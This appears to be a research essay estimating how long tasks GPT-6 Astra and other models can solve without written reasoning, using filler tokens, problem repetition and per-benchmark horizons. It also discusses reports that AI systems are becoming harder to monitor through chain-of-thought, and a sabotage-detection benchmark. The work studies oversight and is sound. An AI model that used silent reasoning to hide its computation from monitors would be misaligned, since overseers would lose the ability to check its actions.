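In September 2026, members of the same project ran 37 of the benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly on ten benchmarks, which left little useful data for fitting the curve. The short-answer benchmarks alone gave an estimated horizon of 2.5 hours but no meaningful upper limit.

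To get a more plausible figure, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, but changing the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance did not vary lowered the estimate to 9 minutes. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that the assumed failures contradict the curve fitted to the real data. The team replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail on some very long ones.

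The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had earlier put Astra's horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone. OpenAI's system card for the model, its published safety report, repeats AISI's warning that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

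At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon should have grown from 3 minutes to about 4 between GPT-5.5 and Astra. Even the low end of the team's best guess is nearly four times that. But the estimates for both models are so uncertain that comparing their scores on the same benchmarks is more informative. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. On a task that requires a chain of up to ten lookups, the score rose from 63 to 100 percent. The team used a new prompt that made Astra more willing to answer immediately, which may account for part of the gain. It also checked for hidden reasoning tokens and found none.

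### Filler tokens as extra width

Filler tokens provide a natural experiment on width. The model reads a problem, then meaningless text such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before answering. The filler adds positions for parallel work but no layers, as in the theorems on padded transformers.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that neither filler tokens nor repeating the problem made a significant difference to how three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, performed on arithmetic. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman had already shown in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a small transformer can learn to use filler tokens. One of their tasks was to determine whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, which is a search through independent candidates. The model learned to use the filler only when its training also included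 detailed worked solutions whose parts could be computed in parallel, and not when each step of the solutions depended on earlier ones.

Several commercial models have since acquired the ability to benefit from filler, though outsiders don't know what in their training produced it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to show it in Greenblatt's tests. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 percent. Counting, rows of dots and dummy Latin text all gave 50 or 51 percent, so the content of the filler hardly mattered. The Astra team later ran a similar test on 897 competition problems that appear to come from the same set.

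| Filler counts up to | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filler) | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| 10 | – | 79.2% |
| 30 | 49.0% | – |
| 50 | – | 83.6% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 86.6% |
| 300 | 51.0% | – |
| 500 | – | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 88.7% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | – |

Parallel work alone therefore removed more than half of Astra's errors, compared with about a ninth of Opus 4.5's. This is the most direct evidence that a leading model can use width to achieve gains that otherwise require written steps or a better model. But the benefit levels off quickly. Opus 4.5 got most of its gain from the first 30 numbers, and counting to 3,000 was slightly worse than counting to 300. Models may not have learned to divide their work among thousands of positions, or the remaining problems may need serial steps that extra positions cannot supply.

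Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem. Opus 4.5 scored 51 percent with five copies, the same as with filler. Attention covers only earlier text, so in the first copy the model processes the given facts before it reaches the question. Unlike filler, a second copy lets it process every word with the whole problem already in context. This seems to matter for some models. On generated arithmetic problems, GPT-5.2 improved from 25 to 33 percent with repetition but gained almost nothing from filler. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53 to 68 percent with repetition and fell to 32 percent with filler.

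Repetition made time horizons about 1.3 times as long for the models that could use it, or about 0.4 doublings. At a doubling every nine months, that equals less than four months of progress. Extra positions in the prompt can therefore account for very little of the growth in time horizons since 2019.

It is also unclear whether the positions help with search. Both of Greenblatt's problem sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and he says his results would look the same if only arithmetic had improved. Astra also gained about 4 points on graduate-level science questions and on a task that involves calculating hashes, but both may require calculation too. On a set of numerical questions about strategic deception, filler lowered its score by up to 14 points.

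### What drives the growth

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes better silent reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model and to "some architectural changes". The base model is the model after pretraining, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason at length. The study's summary gives no separate effects for depth, width and looping. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to models that can do more without written reasoning. The post also treats looping as a possible additional boost.

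A link with perplexity does not identify the cause. Developers can lower perplexity with wider layers, more layers, more experts, or more or better training text, and leading companies have usually changed several of these at once. Perplexity also does not fully account for reasoning performance, since Saunshi and colleagues' small models had nearly equal perplexity but different reasoning scores.

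A press report suggested a more specific cause for Astra's jump. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that The Information cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. If the report is right, the jump would be some evidence that serial steps matter. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report and replied that the depth of current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

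Doubling a model's depth may or may not be enough to matter. Extrapolating back from GPT-5.5 at Ward and colleagues' rate gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for a leading model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Astra's horizon is probably at least 40 times as long. If horizons grew in proportion to depth, twice the depth would account for very little of that increase. But an algorithm that doubles its reach in every round needs only five or six more rounds to reach 40 times as far, and twice the layers could easily provide them. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, running a 12-layer model twice brought a real but moderate gain on word problems.

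Pachocki also did not compare Astra with GPT-5.5, the comparison needed to explain the jump. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 argument's lead author, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. He said the company believed that greater intelligence, not architecture, had made Astra harder to monitor. The November study, which he co-wrote, lists architecture among the causes of silent reasoning. The two positions are compatible if looping contributed only a little, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much it contributed.

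Evidence from other companies' models gives little support to layer count as the main cause. Published layer counts show no upward trend, and Redwood Research estimates that depth doubles only every three to four years, while horizons double in about one. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, the open models Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 94 layers, and DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers but longer vectors, scored 16.2 and 16.7 percent respectively. The 33 extra layers brought no visible advantage, though this is a weak test because the two models had different training.

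Memorization probably explains some of the high scores. Greenblatt rejected several well-known sets of competition problems because Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 percent of them immediately and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. This suggests it had seen the answers. On the problems he kept, its success rate fell smoothly as difficulty increased. Ward and colleagues' benchmarks include some factual recall questions, so their horizon partly measures knowledge.

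But Opus 4.5 must have calculated its answers to generated arithmetic problems, though it may have recalled many of the smaller products and sums from memory. The problems combine six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, and there are about 62 trillion ways to choose even six such numbers, too many to memorize. Opus 4.5 still solved 47 percent of the problems immediately and 59 percent with filler.

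The remaining explanations are greater width and better use of existing width, and the filler experiments favour the second. The same filler gave GPT-4 as many extra positions as Opus 4.5, but GPT-4 could not use them. Greenblatt found that models begin to benefit from repetition fairly suddenly once they are capable enough. Earlier designs already offered this parallel capacity, so training must have taught the later models to use it. Better pretraining would also teach a model more shortcuts, such as ways to merge partial results, which fits the link with perplexity. Wider vectors and more neurons may make such methods easier to learn, but no company has published a test that varies only the width of a leading model.

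### What human minutes leave out

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and people and transformers are slow at different things. The table shows this for Astra on eight of the benchmarks. The first two columns give the share of questions each model got right, without correction for guessing. For the last task, they give the share of sabotage caught at a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent.

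| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% | 1.6 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
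| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |

The longest horizon, for looking for sabotage, is more than 600 times the shortest. This task takes a person hours, probably because there is so much to read, but a transformer processes all the words of a text in parallel. GPT-5.5 did about as well on it as Astra, so Astra's extra abilities don't explain the long horizon. The shortest horizons are on puzzles in which a person tries something, sees what follows and often has to go back. These tasks are the closest to search, and Astra's horizon is under two minutes on all five puzzle types in the table.

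Astra improved a lot on most of these puzzles, so the jump was not limited to reading and recall. The gain in chess may reflect better judgement rather than look-ahead, since networks can learn to solve most chess puzzles without external search. That explanation fits the near doubling of the Tower of London score less well, because Tower of London is a planning task. Astra improved least on Sudoku, by 6 points.

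Even within mathematics, problems that take a person equally long can have very different structures. Greenblatt lists ten examples that should take a student 3 to 4 minutes. One is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3, or 105, which takes two multiplications, or none if the model has memorized the number. Opus 4.5 got it right. Another is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. A network could check all 90 palindromes in parallel and count the eight that qualify. Opus 4.5 got this one wrong, even though it offered more parallel work than the octopus problem, but two problems are weak evidence.

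The number of operations is also a poor guide to the number of serial steps. One of Greenblatt's generated problems is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. It has six operations, and five of them form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. A sum of seven numbers also has six operations, but adding the numbers in pairs takes only three rounds. Each operation on multi-digit numbers may itself take several layers. A success rate averaged over thousands of mixed expressions does not show how long a chain the model can follow.

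Astra's perfect score on ten lookups in a row also doesn't show whether it follows the links one at a time. A model that does so needs at least ten dependent steps, which fit easily into several dozen layers. If the task resembles the *k*-hop task of Sanford and colleagues, their construction covers ten hops with five layers by doubling the distance in each round. Both methods give the right answer, and nobody has examined Astra's internal computation to see which it uses.

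Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in a unit that seems closer to serial steps. They gave each question to o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 solves half of the problems for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. This token horizon has doubled every 437 days, close to the rate for the horizon measured in human minutes.

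o3-mini generated those tokens one after another, each with its own forward pass. OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-5.5, but if it has about 100, that is one layer for every 15 of o3-mini's tokens. Most of the 1,500 tokens therefore cannot have been serial steps that the problem required. Some were probably wording or double-checking, and others were probably calculations that could run in parallel. GPT-5.5 may also have had a stored answer where o3-mini had to compute one. Neither the token count nor the minutes can distinguish between these possibilities.

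A clearer test would fix the total amount of calculation and vary how much of it must happen in order. In an early attempt by meemi and Järviniemi, GPT-3.5 managed one longer chain of function applications but not two short ones. Models of GPT-3.5's generation also could not use filler tokens, so a model like Astra might well give the opposite result.
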